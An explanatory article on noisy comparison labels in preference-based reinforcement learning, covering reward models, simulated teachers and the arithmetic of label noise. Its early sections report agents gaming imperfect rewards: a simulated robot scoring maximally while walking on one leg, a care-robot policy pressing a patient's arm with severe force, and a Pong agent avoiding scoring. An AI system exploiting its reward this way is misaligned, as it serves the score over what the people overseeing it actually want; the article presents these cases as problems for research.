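# Noisy preference labels in reinforcement learning without a reward function, and what denoising methods assume

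## Learning a reward from comparisons when none can be written down

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it tends towards behaviour with a higher return, the sum of the rewards. Someone has to supply the rule that turns states and actions into rewards, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces that rule with one learned from comparisons. A teacher looks at two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the teacher's choices, and its output serves as the agent's reward.

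Teachers get some of these choices wrong. The wrong labels aren't marked, so the reward model fits them along with the right ones, and the agent learns from a partly mistaken reward. Denoising methods discard, reweight or correct labels that are likely to be wrong. Every such method needs some basis for identifying those labels, often how the reward model behaves during training.

### Why the reward may be missing

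Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, use the example of a robot that has to clean a table. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is far from obvious which function would identify a clean table. A sparse reward, which is 1 once the table is clean and 0 until then, is easier to define and matches what the owner wants. But an untrained robot moves at random and almost never cleans the table, so it receives a long run of zeros and can't tell which movements came closer. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give this slow learning as one reason to use preferences. More informative rewards can require extra hardware, such as the accelerometers for detecting an opening door and thermal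 cameras for detecting pouring that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) mention in *PEBBLE*.

Engineers usually respond by adding rewards for partial progress, such as reaching the sponge or moving it across the surface, and penalties for mistakes such as knocking over a glass. They mostly guess how large each should be. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a similar result for self-driving research. Researchers described their design process for eight publications, and in all eight they had tuned weights or revised terms until the agent learned something satisfactory.

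Booth and colleagues then tested the effects of this habit in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of time steps it spends fed, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. With one such function, a standard algorithm called DDQN reached a cumulative score of 232,055, while another standard algorithm, A2C, reached 107. Some of that gap was luck, but a large difference remained in 30 further runs, where the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The reward function had overfitted to DDQN, much as a model can overfit to its training data.

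They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design rewards for this grid. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least some layouts. One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was worth more than being fed, and set the four numbers accordingly. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. This is a single, easy gridworld where any of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of the participants added partial credit.

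A reward that trains an agent quickly can still favor the wrong behavior. Lee and colleagues found that the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot in a common benchmark, can reach the maximum score under its hand-made reward while walking on one leg. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a policy for scratching a patient's itch in a care-robot simulator. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 trained policies passed 75% of the reference reward, and the only two raters, who both worked on the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Perhaps stronger evidence is that two scripted policies, which hop backwards or rock in place, earn a comparable reward.

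The policies in that study were trained on rewards written by language models. Such systems propose reward code, train an agent on it, and revise the code based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the resulting rewards typically far surpass human-written ones, so the claim that nobody can write the reward is weaker than it was in 2017. But these systems still need a way to rank candidate rewards. Most of the methods in the comparison use a benchmark score, which a new task does not have. Others ask a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to judge frames of the behaviour. On a new task, then, a person or a model has to assess what the agent did, and one might as well learn from those assessments directly.

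Besides comparing clips, a person can convey a goal without a formula by demonstrating the task or scoring each clip. Demonstration fails for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores, especially on tasks with continuous movement.

### The training loop

The loop below follows the version in *PEBBLE*, which most later experiments build on.

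1. The agent acts according to its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The program stores every state and action, together with the reward that the current reward model assigns to it.
2. At intervals the program draws pairs of segments from this store.
3. The teacher picks the better segment of each pair. Many versions also let the teacher call a tie or refuse the pair as incomparable, in which case the program drops it.
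4. The program fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. It then goes back over the whole store and overwrites each old reward with the new model's prediction.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the predicted return, and the agent goes back to acting.

Drawing pairs at random works, but the teacher spends time on comparisons whose outcome the reward model could already predict. Two common alternatives are to train several reward models and select the pairs on which they disagree most, or to select pairs for which the predicted probability of preferring one option is closest to one half. Lee and colleagues found both better than random drawing on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, but no better on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. Both methods also matter for label errors, because they show the teacher a disproportionate number of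 pairs that the reward model cannot separate, and some of these will be close calls for the teacher too.

Comparisons need to be collected throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the agent moved on to behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model was unreliable there. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless identical rallies. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows mathematically that a reward model can have a low error on the data it was learned from and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning a true return far below the best achievable one. This happens mainly because optimising the policy shifts the distribution of behaviour away from that data. A sufficiently low test error rules out large regret, but accuracy on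 the labels alone is a poor guide to how well the agent will perform.

Before 2017, systems that learned from comparisons handled small problems, such as movement with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep network and gave the method its modern form. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons from people worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The contractors who supplied most of the comparisons took three to five seconds over each. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, for which no reward existed, in under an hour.

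The method has since spread beyond robots. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists natural language processing among the fields where reward models trained on human feedback have proved effective. There, the teacher typically compares two answers to the same request. Language models have also served as the teacher. Li and colleagues (2026) use them to supply the labels for simulated robots, partly to study what kinds of mistakes such a teacher makes.

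### From choices to a reward

The teacher's answer is a choice between two segments, while the agent needs a number at every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring one segment is a logistic function of the difference in return. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's output at one step, and $\hat G(A)$ for its sum over all the steps of segment A. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A to B is

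$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat G(A)}}{e^{\hat G(A)} + e^{\hat G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat G(A) - \hat G(B))}}.$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Suppose the reward model assigns a return of 3 to segment A and 1 to segment B. The difference in return, or margin, is 2, so the predicted probability that the teacher picks A is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88.

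Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the teacher's answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. With $y = 1$ if the teacher picked A and $y = 0$ if the teacher picked B, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\,y \ln P(A \succ B) - (1-y) \ln P(B \succ A).$$

If the teacher picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13. If the teacher picks B, it is $-\ln 0.12$, about 2.13. The two losses differ by exactly the margin. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the predicted margin is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the teacher didn't pick. That probability is 0.88 if the teacher picks B and 0.12 if the teacher picks A, so the unexpected label produces a gradient about seven times as large.

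A high loss is therefore a possible sign of a flipped label, meaning one that marks the segment with the lower true return as better. But the returns of 3 and 1 are the model's estimates. If the model ranks these two segments wrongly, a correct label for B produces the same loss of 2.13.

The formula depends only on the difference in return between the two segments. If the segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the predictions, so the comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues set it by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. More importantly, the teacher never assigns a value to any individual step, so the network has to infer from many overlapping comparisons which states and actions account for the choices.

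### PEBBLE

Cheng and colleagues build their denoising method on PEBBLE, which they call the "most widely-adopted backbone" of the field. PEBBLE changes the 2017 procedure in two main ways, both intended to get more out of each label.

The first is a phase of exploration before the teacher is involved at all. At the start of training the agent twitches at random, and a teacher who sees two clips of twitching has little to go on. PEBBLE therefore begins by rewarding the agent for novelty. In state $s_t$ it receives

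$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among the states it has already visited. States far from anything familiar pay more. After 10,000 steps of this the robot has moved in a variety of ways, and the first real comparisons have something in them to compare.

The other change is the relabelling in step 5. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from fresh experience, because stored rewards go out of date as the reward model improves. These algorithms waste a great deal of experience. PEBBLE instead uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns repeatedly from stored experience, and recomputes all the stored rewards after every update of the reward model. Relabelling also means that any error the reward model learns from noisy labels spreads to all the stored rewards at once, as does any later correction.

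The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units. Lee and colleagues adopted the ensemble to make learning more stable. On Walker and Cheetah, the teacher answers up to 140 queries every 20,000 steps, and each query compares segments of 50 steps.

On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method on a newer algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 labels it did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six simulated robot-arm tasks, but used 2,500 to 50,000 labels. When people provided the labels, 200 comparisons were enough to get the Walker to use both legs.

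### How researchers count wrong labels

At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 labels would take one person 42 to 69 hours, and Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. For most of their results, they used a scripted teacher instead of a person. The experimenter takes a benchmark task that already has a reward, hides that reward from the agent, and writes a program that adds up the reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues had earlier done the same, calling the program a synthetic oracle.

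A scripted teacher is fast, and the experimenter also knows the right answer to every comparison and can corrupt the answers on purpose. With a human teacher, nobody has access to the reward function behind the choices, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark whose scripted teachers err in several different ways. The simplest corruption flips each correct label with a fixed probability, which Cheng and colleagues call the error rate. The experimenter can then check how many flipped labels a denoising method catches and how many correct ones it discards. Experimenters also use the hidden reward to score the trained agent. Lee and colleagues divide its average true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents did equally well.

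All of this measures agreement with a hidden reward that an engineer wrote. Under the Walker's benchmark reward, a person who prefers two-legged walking to a high-scoring hop on one leg has made an error. The standard robot tasks also penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because nobody can see torque in a video clip. On their Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, human labels produced a clearly better agent than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright. Some of those choices would presumably count as flipped labels under the scripted reward.

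Even this imperfect standard is missing in the tasks the method is meant for. Christiano and colleagues had no reward function for the backflip, so they could only describe the goal in words, watch the result and publish the video. The robot flips and lands on its foot, but nobody can say how many of the 900 comparisons used to train it were wrong.

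## Where wrong preference labels come from

Researchers usually call flipped labels noise, but a label can be flipped for three different reasons. Suppose a teacher watches two clips of the Walker robot and picks the one with the lower benchmark return. The clips may have been so close in quality that the choice was nearly random. The teacher may have seen which clip was better but pressed the wrong key. Or the teacher may want the robot to use both legs, which the benchmark reward doesn't require, and would pick the same clip again.

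### Coin tosses, slips and different standards

The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that annotators sometimes choose the worse segment by chance, whatever the margin. The reward model has to be trained on these choices, because their frequency is the main sign of how large the margin is. If a denoising method removed all of them, the remaining labels would always favor the better segment, and the loss would keep falling as the predicted margin grew without limit.

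*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example in which the right action depends on how much better one outcome is than another. The agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. On average, the gamble is better than the safe action if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. In both cases, a teacher who never errs ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. The labels are therefore identical, and the agent cannot learn which action is right from any number of them.

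If the teacher errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with all margins divided by 10 so that errors are common, it wrongly ranks losing above the safe action in 27% of comparisons. It wrongly ranks the safe action above winning in 25% of comparisons when the prize is 11 and in 29% when the prize is 9. Comparing the error rate for winning with the rate for losing shows whether the prize is larger than the loss.

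A teacher can press the wrong key on any pair, however easy the comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with a margin of 10 should get a flipped label about once in 22,000 comparisons. A teacher who presses the wrong key one time in ten would flip about 2,200 of those labels. The reward model can account for these flipped labels only by shrinking its estimate of the margin.

A teacher whose standard differs from the benchmark's gives labels that are wrong by the benchmark but consistent with each other. The reward model may fit them well, and the agent then learns what the teacher wanted. Whether this is a failure depends on whose standard should count, which is by definition the hidden reward in a scripted experiment but presumably the person's when a robot works in their kitchen.

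Annotators with different standards are a harder case. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the faster of two clips, 40% prefer the steadier one, and all of them are certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this split implies a reward margin of about 0.4, which means the clips are nearly equal. Everyone agrees on a second pair, where one clip is both faster and steadier. If the hidden reward measures speed, the error rate is 40% on the first pair and zero on the second, even though no annotator was careless.

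In principle, one could separate these causes by showing the same teacher the same pair several times. Nearly equal clips would get mixed answers, slips would produce an occasional answer that differs from the rest, and a different standard would produce the same answer every time. But labels are expensive, and in the usual training loop the teacher sees each pair only once.

### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

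Many experiments on wrong labels borrow their teachers from *B-Pref*. Lee and colleagues built all of them from one program with five settings. Write $r_t$ for the hidden reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps. Given segments A and B, the program does the following:

1. If both returns are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it refuses the query.
2. If the returns differ by less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie, which enters the loss as half a vote for each segment.
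3. Otherwise it picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G_\gamma(A) - G_\gamma(B))}}, \qquad G_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t .$$

4. With probability $\varepsilon$, it reverses that pick.

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the choice depends on the difference between the segments. At $\beta = 0$ the program chooses at random, and with infinite $\beta$ it always picks the segment with the higher score. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of early steps, to imitate a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. The error-free teacher, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle, has infinite $\beta$, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other teachers changes one of these settings.

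| Teacher | Changed setting | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | Mostly those on pairs with a small margin |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Those on pairs where the endings favour the worse segment |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | None, but pairs of two poor segments drop out |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | None, but close pairs become ties |
| Mistake | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | One in ten, on any pair |

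The thresholds for skipping and for ties change with the agent's performance. Each equals 10% of the current policy's average reward over a segment's length. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step segment, so the Equal teacher calls a tie whenever the two segments' rewards differ by less than 3. Lee and colleagues let the thresholds change because reward sizes vary widely between tasks. They acknowledge that no single teacher may match a real person, and suggest combining them.

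### Errors that already depend on the pair

Only the mistake teacher produces uniform noise. For the stochastic teacher, the probability of a flipped label at a true margin of $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta |m|}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a wrong label is 38% at a margin of 0.5, 27% at 1, 5% at 3 and less than 1% at 5. The teacher's overall error rate therefore depends on the margins of the pairs that the program selects, rather than being set directly. Multiplying every reward in the task by ten would turn a margin of 1 into a margin of 10 and remove almost all errors on that pair. The same $\beta$ can therefore produce many errors on one task and almost none on another.

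The error rate also changes during training. An agent that has barely learned to move earns almost no reward in any segment, so the margins between segments are small and errors are frequent. Later, a segment of steady walking earns much more than a segment showing a fall, although two segments of good walking may still earn similar rewards.

The way pairs are selected can also affect how many labels are wrong. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on Quadruped with 2,000 queries, the Equal teacher declared more ties when pairs were selected by the reward model's uncertainty than when they were drawn in other ways. A stochastic teacher would err most often on such close pairs.

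The myopic teacher makes different errors because it gives later steps more weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the first step has a weight of about 0.006 and the last a weight of 1. The final ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. Suppose each step of walking earns 1 and everything else earns 0. In segment A, the robot walks for 40 steps and then falls. In segment B, it lies on the ground for 40 steps and then walks for 10. The true returns are 40 for A and 10 for B, but the weighted scores are 3.4 and 6.5, so the myopic teacher picks B.

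That label is flipped at a margin of 30, where the stochastic teacher would almost never err. The myopic teacher also gives the same answer every time it sees the pair, because its $\beta$ is infinite. If the robot moves steadily throughout both clips, the weights scale both scores by the same factor, so the myopic teacher makes no errors.

Myopia in B-Pref is a different standard for judging clips, not a lapse of attention. The usual kind of reward model can't reproduce this standard exactly, because it assigns a step the same reward wherever the step appears, while the myopic teacher's weight for that step depends on its position in the clip.

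### What each teacher does to the agent

Lee and colleagues tested these teachers on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. PEBBLE and a rebuilt version of the 2017 method both performed adequately with the oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but with the stochastic and mistake teachers they "often suffer from poor performance". The paper reports the returns only in charts. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy that replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, but it made little difference on Walker with the mistake teacher.

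Later papers cite this work for a stronger claim than it makes. Cheng and colleagues say it showed that corrupting only 10% of labels "can dramatically degrade the performance", and Li and colleagues also cite it for poor performance at 10%. The original statement is about both the stochastic teacher and the mistake teacher, and it is qualified with "often".

Cheng and colleagues report results for PEBBLE from their own experiments, with the same teachers except the stochastic one. The table shows the average true return per episode for Walker and Quadruped, and the percentage of successful attempts for the arm tasks.

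| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |
| 10% mistakes | 749 | – | 93 | – |
| 30% mistakes | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

When 10% of the preference labels are wrong, performance falls only modestly. Return on Walker drops by about 15%, and the success rate on Button Press drops by seven percentage points.

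PEBBLE still learns both tasks, and its Walker runs at 10% had a standard deviation of 123. Its performance collapses at 30%, even though Cheng and colleagues doubled the Walker labels there from 500 to 1,000. They don't state how many labels the teachers in the upper four rows gave, so the comparison with the mistake teacher is rough. The Hammer figures for those four teachers vary too much between runs to rank the teachers reliably.

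The Equal and Skip teachers did better than the oracle on Quadruped in both sets of experiments, even though the oracle never errs and answers every query. A likely reason is that a correct label on a close pair pushes the reward model towards certainty about a trivial difference, whereas a tie records that the difference is small. If so, forcing a choice causes some of the trouble with close pairs, even when the choice is correct.

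### People do not simply add up rewards

All of B-Pref's teachers start from the sum of rewards within the segment, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They object that this sum ignores where the segment begins and ends. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape loses some reward and the approach has lost none so far. Most people would presumably prefer the escape, and their label would be counted as flipped in a scripted experiment.

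Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. (In the previous section, regret described a whole policy. Here it describes one segment.) Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_H$ is

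$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_H)\Big).$$

The preference probability is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret. For example, suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps away from the goal leave it seven steps away, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Both segments have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices go to the segment that approaches the goal.

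Regret and return can also lead to different judgements when luck affects the outcome. A winning lottery ticket has a high return, but buying it was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they judge.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers first drove a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, then compared clips of it. Their instructions gave the rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

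The partial-return model predicted these preferences with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model with 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more. These people knew the reward function and had practised with it, so this is fairly direct evidence that they were using a standard other than partial return.

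Still, 0.57 is not far below 0.69. It corresponds to a probability of roughly 57% for the answers people chose, against 54% for partial return. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since the data include answers of "same", on which no model can do better than 0.69. But both formulas leave much of what people did on this grid unexplained. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best action when they see it, and Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a task where this is hard.

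The effect on the final policy depended on the amount of data. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always reached it. The comparison somewhat favors partial return, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help that model. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moves at random. All the human evidence comes from one small grid, so it is unclear how large the problem would be on a simulated robot.

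Most systems nevertheless keep the partial-return assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes this to the relative simplicity of learning a reward this way and the amount of research that builds on it. It also notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences follows from either assumption. On robot tasks, the choice of assumption changes what the network's output means. If people judge by regret, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and the agent then treats that number as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences.

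### When people disagree with the benchmark more often than not

Human preference labels can disagree with a benchmark's reward on most pairs. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared existing human labels with the benchmark reward for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. The labels contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs in the pen-human dataset and 55% in the pen-cloned dataset.

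Carelessness can't push the expected error rate above 50%. If a teacher follows the benchmark reward but answers some pairs at random, half of those random answers will be right on average, so even a teacher who never looks at the clips has an expected error rate of 50%. Errors on close pairs have the same limit, because under the Bradley-Terry model the worse segment is never more likely to be chosen. For the rate to exceed 50%, the labels must tend to go against the benchmark reward, so that reversing all of them would improve agreement. This can happen when the teacher judges by a different standard or misreads an instruction, or when a program stores the two answers in the wrong order.

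The sample is small, however. Yang and colleagues describe the human data for this task as 100 pairs. If each dataset has that many, guessing would give 60 or more contradictions about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. The figure for pen-cloned is therefore consistent with guessing, and the figure for pen-human is suggestive at best. Still, these labels have no visible positive relation to the benchmark reward.

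Yang and colleagues call the annotations "exceptionally noisy" and treat the problem as one of label quality. To support this, they added artificial noise to the Quadruped labels, and every method they tested got worse as the noise approached 50%. This shows that random errors do harm, but not that the errors in the Pen data are random. A better check would be to train a reward model on some of the human labels and see whether it predicts the rest. If it does, the annotators followed a standard that the benchmark reward doesn't measure correctly. Perhaps they looked at how the pen ended up, while the benchmark added up reward over all 100 steps.

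An error rate below one half is harder to interpret, because all three causes can produce it. When five students with no background in robotics labelled backflips for Cheng and colleagues, nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert's reward. Some pairs may have been close and some answers may have been slips, but the students had also received no guidance on what makes a backflip good.

### Language and vision models as teachers

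A vision-language model mislabels pairs for reasons that also apply to people, though it doesn't get tired or press the wrong key. Li and colleagues used models from the Qwen 2.5 VL family as teachers on two tasks. The models' error rates ranged from under 1% to 46%, depending on the task and model size. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a cart, the teacher only needs to compare two angles, and most of the wrong labels were on pairs of nearly identical images. In the other task, a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. The errors were again often on similar images, but the teacher also has to judge three-dimensional distances from a flat picture, and the goal sometimes hides almost all of the ball.

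Two segments can look alike without having similar returns, so visually similar pairs are not always close pairs in the Bradley-Terry model. Two images of a slightly tilted pole probably have similar rewards, so a wrong label does little harm. A ball just inside the goal can look almost the same as one just outside it, even though their rewards differ greatly. Li and colleagues formalize this distinction in models of label error, some based on how similar two segments are and others on the predicted margin.

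A hidden ball causes errors that are harder to correct. Asking the same model again doesn't help if the picture lacks the information, and a person looking at the same picture would have the same problem. Several teachers could then agree on a wrong label, unless one of them sees the scene from another angle.

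## What a constant error rate does to the learned reward, and how to correct for it

Slips are the simplest of these errors to analyse because they affect every pair with the same probability, whatever the clips contain. Probably no real teacher errs in exactly this way, but the standard corrections start from this assumption, and the arithmetic shows which parts of the learned reward are damaged by wrong labels.

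### Large margins shrink the most

Suppose the teacher chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and a slip then reverses the answer with probability $e$. Write $m$ for the true margin of segment A over segment B, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+\exp(-m))$ for the logistic function. The label names A if the teacher chose A and made no slip, or chose B and slipped. The probability of a label for A is therefore

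$$q = (1-e)\,\sigma(m) + e\,(1-\sigma(m)) = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(m).$$

Without slips, this probability approaches 1 as the margin grows, but with $e = 0.2$ it never exceeds 0.8, because the teacher slips on one in five pairs, however easy they are.

An ordinary reward model ignores labeling errors and treats $q$ as the logistic function of a margin, so with enough labels it learns the apparent margin $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a true margin of 2 and $e = 0.2$, $q$ is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.881 = 0.728$, and the apparent margin is $\ln(0.728/0.272) = 0.99$. At this error rate, a true margin of 4 gives an apparent margin of 1.32, and no apparent margin can exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or 1.39.

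| True margin | Apparent margin, $e = 0.1$ | $e = 0.2$ | $e = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The better segment still wins more than half of the labels, so the learned reward keeps the order of the segments, but it shrinks large margins proportionally more than small ones. On close pairs, the apparent margin is about $(1-2e)$ times the true one. If all pairs were close, the whole reward would shrink by that factor, which wouldn't change which policy is best. But at $e = 0.2$, a margin of 1 keeps 57% of its size and a margin of 6 keeps only 23%. Rescaling the learned reward to a fixed spread, as Christiano and colleagues do, can't correct this uneven shrinkage.

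One consequence is that the reward model underestimates how bad rare disasters are. Suppose a robot can walk steadily or run. In four segments out of five, running earns 1 more than walking, and in the fifth the robot falls and earns 6 less. On average, running is worse by 0.4. If the teacher compares these segments with steady walking and mislabels 20% of the comparisons, the reward model learns differences of 0.57 and −1.38, which make running look better by 0.18 on average. The agent therefore learns to run, even though the learned reward ranks every pair of segments correctly.

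Differences in return must also add up, so if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4. At $e = 0.2$, the apparent margins are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no reward function can match all three. A reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons learns margins of about 0.79 for each neighbouring pair and 1.58 for A over C. If the teacher never compares A with C, the model learns 0.99 for each neighbouring pair instead. Under uniform noise, the learned reward therefore depends partly on which pairs the program selects.

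The mistake teacher of B-Pref, which Cheng and colleagues also use, is a special case because it picks the better segment with probability $1-e$ on every pair, whatever the true margin. At $e = 0.1$, a pair with a margin of 0.1 and a pair with a margin of 10 both have an apparent margin of 2.20. The labels therefore carry no direct information about reward spacing for the noise to distort. Whatever spacing the reward model learns comes from fitting one reward to many overlapping comparisons. Experiments with this teacher therefore test whether a method recovers the order of the segments, but are a poor test of whether it recovers the sizes of the margins.

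### How many labels the noise costs

On a close pair, $\sigma(m)$ is about $\frac12 + \frac{m}{4}$, so the better segment wins about $\frac12 + (1-2e)\frac{m}{4}$ of the labels. The noise shrinks this share's distance from one half by the factor $(1-2e)$. The sampling error of the share after $n$ labels is about $\frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$, so the number of labels needed to detect the distance grows with its inverse square. Detecting the preference therefore takes about $\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$ times as many noisy labels as clean ones.

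For example, at a margin of 0.5, a teacher without slips picks the better of two segments 62% of the time, and about 67 labels are needed for the excess over 50% to equal two standard errors. With $e = 0.3$, the teacher picks the better segment 55% of the time, and about 417 labels are needed, or 6.25 times as many. The number of labels grows by a factor of 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

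Slips increase the number of labels needed to estimate a margin, and the increase is much larger for wide margins than for close pairs. At a margin of 4, a teacher without slips picks the worse segment in 1.8% of comparisons, and the size of the margin has to be estimated from that small percentage. With $e = 0.2$, the teacher picks the worse segment in 21% of comparisons, nearly always because of a slip, and estimating the margin to the same precision takes about 26 times as many labels.

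For the mistake teacher, whose clean labels are always right, we can instead measure how many bits of information a label gives about the correct answer. If the question is evenly balanced, a clean answer gives 1 bit, an answer with a 10% error rate gives 0.53 bits, and one with a 30% error rate gives 0.12 bits. PEBBLE's 500 Walker labels at a 10% error rate therefore carried about as much information as 265 clean ones, and its 1,000 labels at 30% carried only about as much as 120. Its collapse at 30% may be partly due to a shortage of data.

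The same calculation helps explain a milder result. Yang and colleagues tested a method that first learns general features of the robot's behaviour without labels, then uses 2,000 labelled pairs to identify the task. With 20% of the labels flipped, its performance on Quadruped declined gradually and stayed above that of every competing method. At that error rate, 2,000 labels are worth about 560 clean ones. In a separate test, under a somewhat different protocol, cutting the clean labels from 2,000 to 200 reduced the method's performance by only about 10%. The method may therefore tolerate flipped labels because it needs few clean ones, even if it can't recognise which labels are wrong.

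### Errors above one half

If the error probability differs between pairs, with value $e_x$ on pair $x$, the label probability becomes $e_x + (1-2e_x)\,\sigma(m)$. Most labels favor the better segment if $e_x$ is below one half. At one half, each label is equally likely to favor either segment. Above one half, most labels favor the worse segment, and collecting more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. For example, if the teacher errs on an easy pair 60% of the time, the majority of five labels is wrong 68% of the time.

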